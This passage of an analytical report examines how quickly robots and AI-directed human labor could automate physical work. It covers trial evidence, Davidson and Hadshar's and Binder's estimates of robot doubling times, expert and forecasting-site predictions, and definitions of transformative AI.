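| Warehouses | Moving shelves, unloading boxes, picking and stowing | Dropped items, crowded shelves and the cost of exceptions | Strong: 100,000 stowing attempts checked by people |
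| Mines | Driverless haul trucks | Repairs, explosives and other varied manual work | Company figures, supported by years of further purchases |
| Farms | Milking; steering tractors | Delicate, hidden fruit and short seasons | Good for milking; mostly older tests for picking |
| Building sites | Marking floors, digging and laying plain walls | Constant change, and moving machines between jobs | Mostly makers' claims; Japan's earlier robots seldom lasted |
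| Care | Monitoring residents; lifting with a carer present | Safe touch, trust and liability | Studies of Japanese homes, with little on autonomous physical care |

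## People directed by AI, and robots that build robots

If AI masters cognitive work while robots are still clumsy, people will still do most physical work, but AI could tell them how. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect physical production to speed up in three stages. First AI directs human workers, then robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, and finally very small machines do the same much faster.

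### AI-directed human labor

AI could guide people through physical work they haven't been trained to do. For example, a laid-off accountant wearing a camera and an earpiece could replace a worn seal on a water pump. The AI would tell her which bolts to loosen and warn her if she was about to fit the seal backwards, while she would supply the dexterity and sense of touch that robots lack. AI could also search recordings from a whole factory for wasted steps, or replan work on a building site whenever a delivery is late. None of this needs new robots, so it could spread quickly if workers accept constant monitoring. The recordings would also help train robots.

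Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors, which come to 12, and round down.

| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | In mostly manual jobs, the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 times | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
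| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move into manual jobs; no data given |

The "very best" here means workers three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 700. The first factor therefore assumes that AI can raise an average worker to slightly above that level.

### Trials of AI guidance

Guidance can help beginners a lot with an unfamiliar procedure. In *Real-time Noise-Resilient Augmented Reality for Sustainable Industrial Maintenance in Industry 5.0*, 20 people with no mechanical experience replaced pump seals. Instructions overlaid on their view cut their time by 30 percent, making them about 1.4 times as fast, and cut their errors by 51 percent.

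*Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance on a more delicate job. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound got half a day of training and some practice, then scanned 240 patients' hearts while software showed them how to move the probe. All of the nurses' scans, like all of the experts', were good enough to judge the four main measures. The nurses did worse on a large vein near the heart, which doctors could assess in 78 percent of the nurses' scans and 98 percent of the experts'. No nurses worked without the software, so the trial doesn't show how much of their success was due to AI.

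Other ultrasound results are weaker. In *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound*, staff in rural and remote communities got usable images in 72 percent of attempts with the probe beside the breastbone and 55 percent with it near the tip of the heart. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant* found that AI slowed abdominal scans without improving them. Novices took 85 seconds with AI and 53 without it, and more experienced trainees took 44 seconds with it and 28 without.

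AI also seems to coach about as well as a human expert, at least in simulators. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* randomly assigned 97 medical trainees to receive AI feedback, expert instruction or no live feedback while they practised removing simulated brain tumors. The AI group had the highest combined performance score, though expert judges rated it about the same as the group with an instructor. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a review of three such trials, found no significant difference in technical skill between trainees coached by AI and those taught by experts. But a simulator can record every movement exactly, and a camera on a building site can't.

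The largest test of hands-on work over many weeks was less encouraging. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to carry out laboratory procedures without a teacher. Half could use leading AI models as well as the web. Only 5.2 percent of that group finished the core sequence, against 6.6 percent of the others. The AI group did get further through most procedures, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models dated from mid-2025, and participants typed questions and uploaded pictures instead of wearing a camera.

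Ordinary workplaces add further problems. According to *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a review of smart glasses, a useful assistant must distinguish harmless variations from mistakes and keep its place when someone interrupts the job. It must also cope with noise, gloves, dust and out-of-date procedures. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), eight people assembling a product with camera-based guidance got higher overall scores but did not work faster or fail fewer stages.

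A gain of 1.4 times is therefore a reasonable guess for beginners. Nobody has shown a doubling for experienced workers, who have less to learn.

### Better firms and more hands

The threefold gain from better-run firms looks too high. Damon Binder notes in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more than the average one from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as management and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error. Closing the fixable third would multiply the average factory's output by about 1.2. The gain could be larger, since AI might manage better than any person does, or smaller, since the best firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, whom the first factor already counts.

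The third factor depends on how many people are available to switch. If half of American jobs are mainly physical, doubling the manual workforce would require everyone else to move into it, including people who would rather retire. Poorer countries have proportionally fewer office workers to move. New workers also need tools and space. In a common economic formula, output is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of about 0.6 if the machinery stays the same, so twice as many workers would produce about 1.5 times as much.

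Multiplying 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 gives an increase of about 2.5 times, not ten. That figure is based on trials of early tools, and better AI could raise the increase further. But even 2.5 times would be very large, and some of the extra labor could go into building the first robot factories.

### Robots that make more robots

The second stage begins when machines can do all the physical work needed to make more machines. One factory would make motors, another machine tools, and others steel, chips and parts for new factories, so the network as a whole could reproduce without any single robot copying itself. The speed of this process can be measured by the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes the number of working robots to double. The world's industrial robots have recently had a doubling time of about six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that in this stage the doubling time would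 start at around one year, given today's physical technology and plentiful AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies.

They reach this figure in two ways. One is to divide the value of factories' physical capital by the value the factories add each year. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about 2.1 years to produce as much capital as it already has. (The essay mistakenly gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Human labor makes up about half the cost, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than offset the cost of the robots that replace it. They then assume that AI makes production two to four times as efficient, which reduces the doubling time to a year or less. If better management raised efficiency by only 20 percent, the doubling time would be about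 1.7 years.

The other estimate compares a robot's earnings with its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock would do three times as much work, and Davidson and Hadshar double that because AI would make it more productive than an average worker. The robot would therefore earn $240,000 a year and, at a cost of $100,000, would pay for itself in five months.

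Five months is too short, because the $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory's cost. If a factory normally spreads its construction cost over ten years of output, but must fund a second factory from one year's output, that part of each robot's cost rises tenfold. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human cognitive work that AI would do almost for free.

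The result depends heavily on the robot's skill. A robot that worked around the clock at a quarter of human speed would earn $30,000 a year and take more than three years to repay its $100,000 cost, by which time it might be worn out.

### Binder's calculation

Both estimates treat a dollar of output as if it could become a dollar's worth of any machine, but a biscuit factory can't make lathes. Binder avoids this problem with US government tables that record what about 400 industries buy from one another. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, its output must satisfy

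x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the materials and services each one uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, and K the equipment each one needs per dollar of yearly output. The growth rate g that solves the equation is the fastest the economy can sustain, and the doubling time is ln 2/g. The table shows Binder's results for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance.

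| Assumption, added to those above it | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, and computers, replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to become useful, and buildings six | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

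In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude from economic theory that self-replicating machines would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research.

These rates apply to an economy already arranged for growth, in which machinery makes up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent in the United States. Binder finds that, starting from today's economy, energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, would take four or five years to double after full automation, and about half as long to double again. Robots would multiply much sooner, passing 20 million in about the fourth year. However, the model assumes that a planner directs all investment towards growth and makes no mistakes.

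### Why later doublings could be shorter

If robots and the factories that make them became half as expensive, the same output would build twice as many, and the doubling time would halve. The experience curve suggests that costs fall as production grows. If costs halve after every m doublings and the first doubling takes a time T, the one that follows n earlier doublings takes

T × 2^(−n/m)

Davidson and Hadshar expect m to be between 1 and 5, based on the record of other industries. The table shows how long ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would take if the first doubling took a year. The second row uses the recent fall in humanoid prices, roughly 8 percent per doubling.

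| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 8.3 | 7.1 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years |

For this to work, mines, power stations and buildings would have to get cheaper along with robots, because whichever improved most slowly would hold back the rest.

In the speculative third stage, factories would shrink to the size of insects or smaller, since small things are quicker to build. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison shows only that complicated things can reproduce that fast, since fruit flies can't be instructed to build factories.

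### Objections and replies

Factories usually take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder finds that even if new structures took two years on average to become useful, output could double in about 1.4 years. Delays limit faster growth more. Suppose output would double every six months if new machinery started work at once. A six-month delay would lengthen the doubling time to about nine months. If the machinery then became ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about three months.

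Metal shortages would barely slow growth, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two or three times as much capital when they move to poorer ore, which barely changes the growth rate. Oil is a harder limit, because building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of the reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to around a year and a half. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is too little for a reliable supply.

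Long supply chains are a more serious problem for his method. A table with 400 industries may not show a shortage of one kind of machine or chip. When readers suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, but he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail. He also treats the United States as a closed economy, although its robot makers would need either China's rare-earth magnets or new magnet plants of their own.

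Factories also depend on workers' tacit (unspoken) knowledge. Packers at the Chinese company Alibaba departed from a computer's instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, according to *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. These departures slowed the work overall, but some packers had information that the algorithm lacked. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because techniques are easier to show than to describe. AI could learn much of this knowledge from recordings of skilled workers, but cameras wouldn't capture what the workers feel with their hands.

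Regulation could slow all of this. Binder thinks no ban would last, because factories would move to places that allowed them and other countries would fear falling behind. That is plausible for robot factories, but mines can only be built where there is ore. His fastest estimates, of four to eight months per doubling, also assume that AI eliminates the time spent waiting for permits.

Another objection is that people would not want so many goods. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore support more than three doublings of output, if people who have lost their wages have another income. Beyond that, growth might depend on governments and companies wanting more weapons, computers or factories for their own purposes.

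The last few percent of tasks may be the hardest to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This is right if the freed workers can learn the task quickly, but not if it takes years of training, as repairing heavy machinery does. Production could also grow much less if people did a larger share of the work. If they did half, it could only double before labor ran short, and people still do well over half the work in most of the trades that build and maintain factories.

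## What experts, surveys and forecasting sites predict

Calculations of how fast robots could multiply assume robots that already control their bodies as well as people do. Forecasts of when such robots will exist range from 2028 to the next century, and several of the most confident forecasters sell robots. Some of the disagreement is about technology, but much of it comes from how the questions are worded.

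### Laundry, LEGO and a 5-kilometre race

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those contacted. It was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). None of the six venues specializes in robotics, so most respondents probably knew little more about robot hands than other computer scientists do.

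Four of the survey's 39 tasks were physical. For each task, about 250 people estimated when it would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes an earlier survey of 352 researchers, conducted in 2016, that included three of the same tasks.

| Task | Required standard | Median date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 | Status in December 2026 |
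|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | About 2022 | By 2033 | Not shown at that speed |
| Assemble LEGO | Any set, from its instructions, with non-specialized hardware | 2026 | By 2033 | Not shown for any set |
| Run 5 kilometres | Beat the fastest people through city streets on two legs | 2026 | By 2033 | Met in effect |
| Wire a new house | One sentence of instruction and no further help | Not in the survey | After 2033 | Not shown |

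In April 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometres in 12 minutes, which no person has done. The 2016 forecast was therefore almost exactly right, although running does not require a robot to use its hands.

The laundry forecast was too early. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 90 percent chance of success by 2026. DYNA's robot takes about 90 seconds to fold a shirt, while a shop assistant takes well under a minute. Nobody has closed that gap with the full range of ordinary clothes, though one could argue that a well-funded laboratory could do so within a year, which is all that "feasible" requires. Laboratory robots have assembled particular LEGO structures. The most similar task in Epoch AI's February 2026 assessment was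 furniture assembly, and robots could do only parts of it.

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 forecasts after six and a half years. He judged that AI had met 10 of 32 milestones, while the experts' answers implied about 9. The forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.21 (lower is better). Giving every milestone a 31 percent chance would have scored about as well, although nobody could have known in 2016 that 31 percent was the right number. Levermore found that text and coding had advanced faster than the experts expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly.

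That pattern has since become much stronger. In 2016 the median researcher expected robots to fold laundry in five and a half years and AI to produce theorems fit for top journals in fifty. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, while folding laundry was still a research problem for robots. The 2023 respondents made the same mistake about mathematics, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it produced publishable theorems. AI researchers have therefore poorly predicted the order in which AI would acquire skills, even within cognitive work, which they know best.

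Their views on physical tasks also barely changed during the year ChatGPT appeared. Among respondents who named a year for a 50 percent chance, the estimates for laundry and LEGO moved by less than a year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The estimate for the race became about three and a half years earlier.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey's best-known forecasts cover all human work. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance of full automation of labor by 2116, which Grace and colleagues defined as the point at which machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

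The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations was more than 60 years in all three surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is odd, because an occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job.

The survey gives no evidence that the extra decades are time for robots to catch up with software. Both questions covered physical work. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, followed by science. They expected AI researchers to be automated later than surgeons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were instructed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

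Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be hard to automate. Respondents who have just thought of such a job may well give a later date.

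The method of combining answers widens the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each person gave, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. If 40 percent of respondents thought full automation almost impossible this century, the other 60 percent would have to be 83 percent sure, on average, before the combined forecast reached 50 percent (0.5/0.6). A skeptical minority can therefore delay the 50 percent date by decades. The dates for a 10 percent chance, which depend more on the optimists, are only ten years apart, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

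The answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half gave the chance for particular years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's implied 34. Because rewording the question can double the predicted wait, neither 2047 nor 2116 is much use as an estimate for robots.

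### A panel that leaves physical work out

A newer panel avoids some of these problems by defining the event it forecasts more carefully, but its main forecast excludes robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The panel was asked about AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent at 90 percent or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, experts gave a median year of 2050, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

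The 2050 date assumes that the event happens, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. This panel therefore expects AI to master desk work later than the 2023 respondents expected it to master both desk and physical work. The two groups disagree so much that at least one of them must be a poor guide.

The panel already seems to be underestimating AI progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If general AI keeps advancing faster than expected and also learns to control robots, forecasts that assume slow AI progress will also put the automation of physical work too late.

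### Forecasting sites

Forecasting sites update more often and usually state in advance what would count. Most questions about robots attract few forecasters, however.

In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 74 percent that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030. The forecast was 45 percent the previous autumn. Price isn't the obstacle, since Unitree's G1 sells for about $13,500, though 1X's Neo, at exactly $20,000, would just miss the limit. The outcome depends on what counts as general-purpose and as learning from video, and a robot could meet both conditions while doing its new tasks badly.

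In November 2025, 53 Metaculus forecasters gave August 2032 as their median date for a reliable, general household robot. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by April 2029 and a 75 percent chance by June 2038.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were more optimistic. In July 2025 they gave a 52 percent chance to *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030. The terms are demanding:

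- The robot must work on its own in a variety of homes, including ones with several levels, and handle fragile objects safely.
- It must do at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry (with ironing and putting away), dishes, cooking, plant care and pet care.
- It must match or beat most people's quality, in no more than five times their average time.
- It may fail in a way that needs human help in at most 5 percent of chores.
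- Independent reviews or case studies from real homes must document all this.

Under the terms as written, even a robot that couldn't cook would have to repot plants and groom the cat. In September 2026, Figure's humanoids failed 44 percent of their trials on three easier chores. Rapid progress could change this, and the robot only has to exist, not be on sale. Still, a better-than-even chance before 2030 looks too high if the judge applies those terms strictly as written.

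Forecasts for child care robots are even later. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) is about a robot that the public can buy and that can change a baby's diaper reliably, safely and without help. The median forecast was July 2041, from only 18 forecasters. Forecasts for cheap robotic arms are much earlier. In December 2024, the median for Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available*, which specifies a price under $1,000, was December 2031, from 32 forecasters.

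Some of these forecasts fail a simple check. In October 2025, the 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) predicted sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Fortune (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast that yearly shipments will climb from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, which would add up to only about 2.4 million humanoids of every kind. In November 2025, another question with 219 forecasters still showed a 25 percent chance that machines had matched a kindergartner at building LEGO by April of that year, apparently because many people never update their forecasts.

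### Company heads and roboticists

The shortest timelines come from people who run robot companies. Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* reports that David Reger, the founder of the German robot maker Neura Robotics, expects robots to take over every physical task in two to five years. He cites the pace of development and claims he can train a robot for a task faster than he can train a person. Even if that is true of some tasks, training speed doesn't determine how many robots will exist. The chief executive of another humanoid company predicted that 10 percent of American households would have robots by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, more than five times the total implied by Bank of America's forecast.

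Elon Musk has an unusually direct financial interest in optimism about humanoid robots. *Are humanoid robots creepy?* (Cone and McLoughlin, 2025) notes that his Tesla pay deal reportedly doesn't pay out in full until the company has sold a million humanoids.

In December 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that several leaders of humanoid robot companies were trying to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared current humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. These statements deserve more weight than Reger's because they could discourage investment in the speakers' own companies.

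Robot-learning researchers tend to predict capable home robots by around 2030. Sergey Levine said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that his median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own was 2030, because he expects robots in use to collect the data that improves them. His company, Physical Intelligence, needs investors to believe this, but it also has some of the best published results for robots in unfamiliar homes.

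Ken Goldberg expects a longer wait because robot data is scarce. In 2025 he said that humanoids with human-like skills would not arrive within two, five or even ten years. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Ambi Robotics, sells machines that don't rely on learning alone. *The age of thinking machines*, by McKinsey, a firm that advises companies on automation, predicts that most growth in robots will come between 2035 and 2040.

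*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives the most detailed sceptical forecast. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company, Rethink Robotics, sold thousands of robots with a humanoid upper body to factories. He now works at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and would gain if customers lost interest in legged ones.

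Brooks supports the forecast with a list of things humanoids could not do, but parts of it quickly became outdated. He wrote that the most optimistic companies' robots had not been shown doing practical work, though Figure's had already loaded parts at BMW. He also wrote that every plan for homes relied on teleoperation, but nine months later Figure's robots were making beds in strangers' homes without it. His point about care has held up better, since no humanoid on the market can steady a frail person as they walk or help them off a toilet. Lighter, safer robots are too weak for either task.

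Brooks's forecast will be hard to score because he says that dexterity may improve "markedly" by 2036 and still be pathetic, so a robot that could cook dinner clumsily might not prove him wrong. His argument about adoption is stronger. He says that serving a mass market is far harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

### How earlier predictions turned out

People have been predicting the end of physical labor for a long time. The table gives some dated forecasts whose time has come.

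| Forecaster and date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Wrong by at least four decades |
| South Korean government, 2006 | A robot in every home by 2020 | Robot vacuums spread, but no general home robot did |
| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home before 2026 | Correct |
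| Musk, April 2022 | Optimus in production in 2023, he hoped | Only prototypes |
| Musk, July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025 and, he hoped, high production for other companies in 2026 | First customer deliveries now due in late 2027 |
| Musk, January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work by the end of the year | In January 2026 he said Tesla's factories were not using them in any material way |

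Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every January and considers them good, though slightly too optimistic. His record is better than Musk's, but the two made different kinds of prediction. Many of Brooks's dates are the earliest he thinks possible, so they are wrong only if the technology arrives sooner, whereas Musk's are deadlines, which any delay can make wrong. A fair test of Brooks would use the dates by which he expects things to happen, and he gives fewer of those.

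He also acknowledges that he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by 38 percent a year for eight years. He calls that a very high rate for a complex technology. Humanoid output would have to grow even faster, and for longer, to reach 100 million robots by the early 2040s.

Given this record, dates from company heads deserve little weight, and those from sceptics are safer mainly because they are easier to meet. The best current evidence against the sceptics is that general AI models have recently become better at controlling robots. Most of the forecasts below were made before that progress.

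| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance given | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Machines match a kindergartner at building LEGO | March 2027 | November 2025 |
| Musk | First customer deliveries of Optimus | Late 2027 | 2026 |
| Reger, in Tom's Guide | Robots take over every physical task | Two to five years | 2026 |
| Metaculus | Robot under $20,000 that learns from video | 74% before 2030 | July 2026 |
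| Manifold | Reliable, general household robot | 52% before 2030 | July 2025 |
| Levine | Robots can run a household on their own | 2030 | 2025 |
| Metaculus | General-purpose manipulator under $1,000 | December 2031 | December 2024 |
| Metaculus | Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | November 2025 |
| Grace and colleagues | Robots fold laundry like a store employee | 50% by 2033 | October 2023 |
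| Goldberg | Humanoids with human-like skills | After 2035 | 2025 |
| Brooks | Robots in use have better than "pathetic" dexterity | After 2036 | March 2025 |
| Metaculus | Robot on sale that can change a diaper | July 2041 | November 2025 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
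| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | October 2023 |

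## Whether AI can be transformative without automating physical work

Many forecasters expect AI to master cognitive work years or decades before robots can do most physical work. Whether AI could transform the world in the meantime depends partly on what counts as transformation and on how much extra cognitive work can achieve while people still do the lifting, repairing and nursing.

### What each definition requires of robots

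In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed defining transformative AI as AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only the size of the change matters, so AI could qualify without robots. Under Karnofsky's more concrete criteria, AI could also qualify by doing everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then caused such a change. Or it could qualify by being able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that account for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. AI without robots might meet the science criterion but would probably not meet the wage criterion, since fully remote jobs earn less than half of all wages even in the United States.

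Other definitions use economic growth. Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* set the threshold for explosive growth at 30 percent a year. At that rate, the world would become 1,000 times wealthier in a generation, according to Understanding AI's *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth*. Davidson's threshold is much harder to meet than Karnofsky's, because the industrial revolution never brought growth anywhere near that rate.

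OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Ajeya Cotra edits, describes a dispute about whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. The answer depends heavily on how one measures "most", but AI confined to computers could do less than half of American work, measured by either tasks or pay.

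In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calls such disputes unproductive and proposes a clearer milestone. AI is self-sufficient if it could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Robots would have to run the mines, power plants and chip factories that AI depends on, and repair one another. They wouldn't have to look after children or cut hair, and they could be slower and more expensive than human workers. Full automation of labor would require robots to do those jobs too, and to at least match human workers on speed and cost. Cotra has also described a stage well past self-sufficiency at which people would be "worse than useless" in any contest with a measurable physical outcome, such as mining ore or sending something to space.

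Suppose AI does every remote job better and more cheaply than people, but robots can do no more than they could in December 2026. Nurses, electricians and miners still go to work. The table shows whether AI in this scenario counts as transformative under each definition.

| Definition | What robots must do | Does this world qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do any remote job | Nothing | Yes |
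| Karnofsky's transformative AI | Nothing, if AI changes enough without them | Possibly |
| Growth of 30 percent a year | Depends on how well cognitive work replaces physical work | Perhaps briefly |
| OpenAI's artificial general intelligence | Enough to bring AI's share of valuable work to "most" | Arguable, but probably not |
| Self-sufficient AI | All the physical work that keeps AI running and growing | No |
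| Full automation of labor | Every physical job, better and more cheaply than people | No |

### The bottleneck argument

A builder with unlimited free architects still needs roofers. Economists can express this kind of bottleneck with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. If cognitive and physical work have equal weight,

Y = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

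Here Y is output, and C and P are the amounts of cognitive and physical work. All three start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one kind of work with the other. If cognitive work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, firms use σ percent more cognitive work per unit of physical work.

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/P). As cognitive work grows without limit, 0.5/C shrinks to zero and output approaches 2, double its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.2, the ceiling is 2^(1/4), or 1.19, a gain of 19 percent. With an elasticity of 2, there is no ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in cognitive work raises output about thirtyfold, to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)² = 30.25.

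These results assume that nobody changes jobs. If half of the displaced office workers moved into physical work and did it as well as the people already there, physical work would increase by half. The last column of the table includes this increase.

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the cognitive work | Output with unlimited cognitive work | The same, if half of office workers switch |
|---|---|---|---|
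| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit | No limit |

A doubling of output would be a historic event, but over ten years it amounts to growth of about 7 percent a year. Explosive growth, at 30 percent a year, would double output in 2.6 years. If AI could at most double output, the economy could therefore reach that rate only if companies adopted AI extremely fast, and it couldn't sustain it.

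### Is the elasticity above or below one?

Economists rarely measure the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work directly, so they use estimates for similar pairs. Epoch AI considered three values for remote and on-site work. The lowest, 0.5, is used in some studies for food and other goods, on the grounds that few things are harder to replace than food. The middle value, about 4, comes from a review of 682 estimates for skilled and unskilled workers, after correcting for a tendency to publish low figures. The highest, 12.9, comes from American data since 2008 and relies heavily on the Covid-19 pandemic, when about a third of workers switched to remote work but GDP fell only 9.2 percent between late 2019 and the spring of 2020.

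Epoch AI then calculated what would happen if AI multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and half of the displaced people moved to on-site work. US GDP would roughly double with an elasticity of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Epoch AI treats the tenfold case as more likely.

The pandemic is poor evidence for such a high value. The work that moved online was the easiest to move, and it didn't replace the work of nurses, farm workers and power plant crews, who stayed on site. Government spending also supported the economy, and Epoch AI concedes that its 12.9 deserves "a huge grain of salt". Comparing skilled and unskilled workers is also a poor match for comparing remote and physical work, since surgeons are skilled but work with their hands, and many call-centre workers have no degree.

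Even a correct estimate of the elasticity might not hold for a hundredfold change. Firms would make the easy substitutions first, such as replacing a site visit with a video inspection. The remaining tasks would require physical work no matter how much advice was available, so the elasticity would fall.

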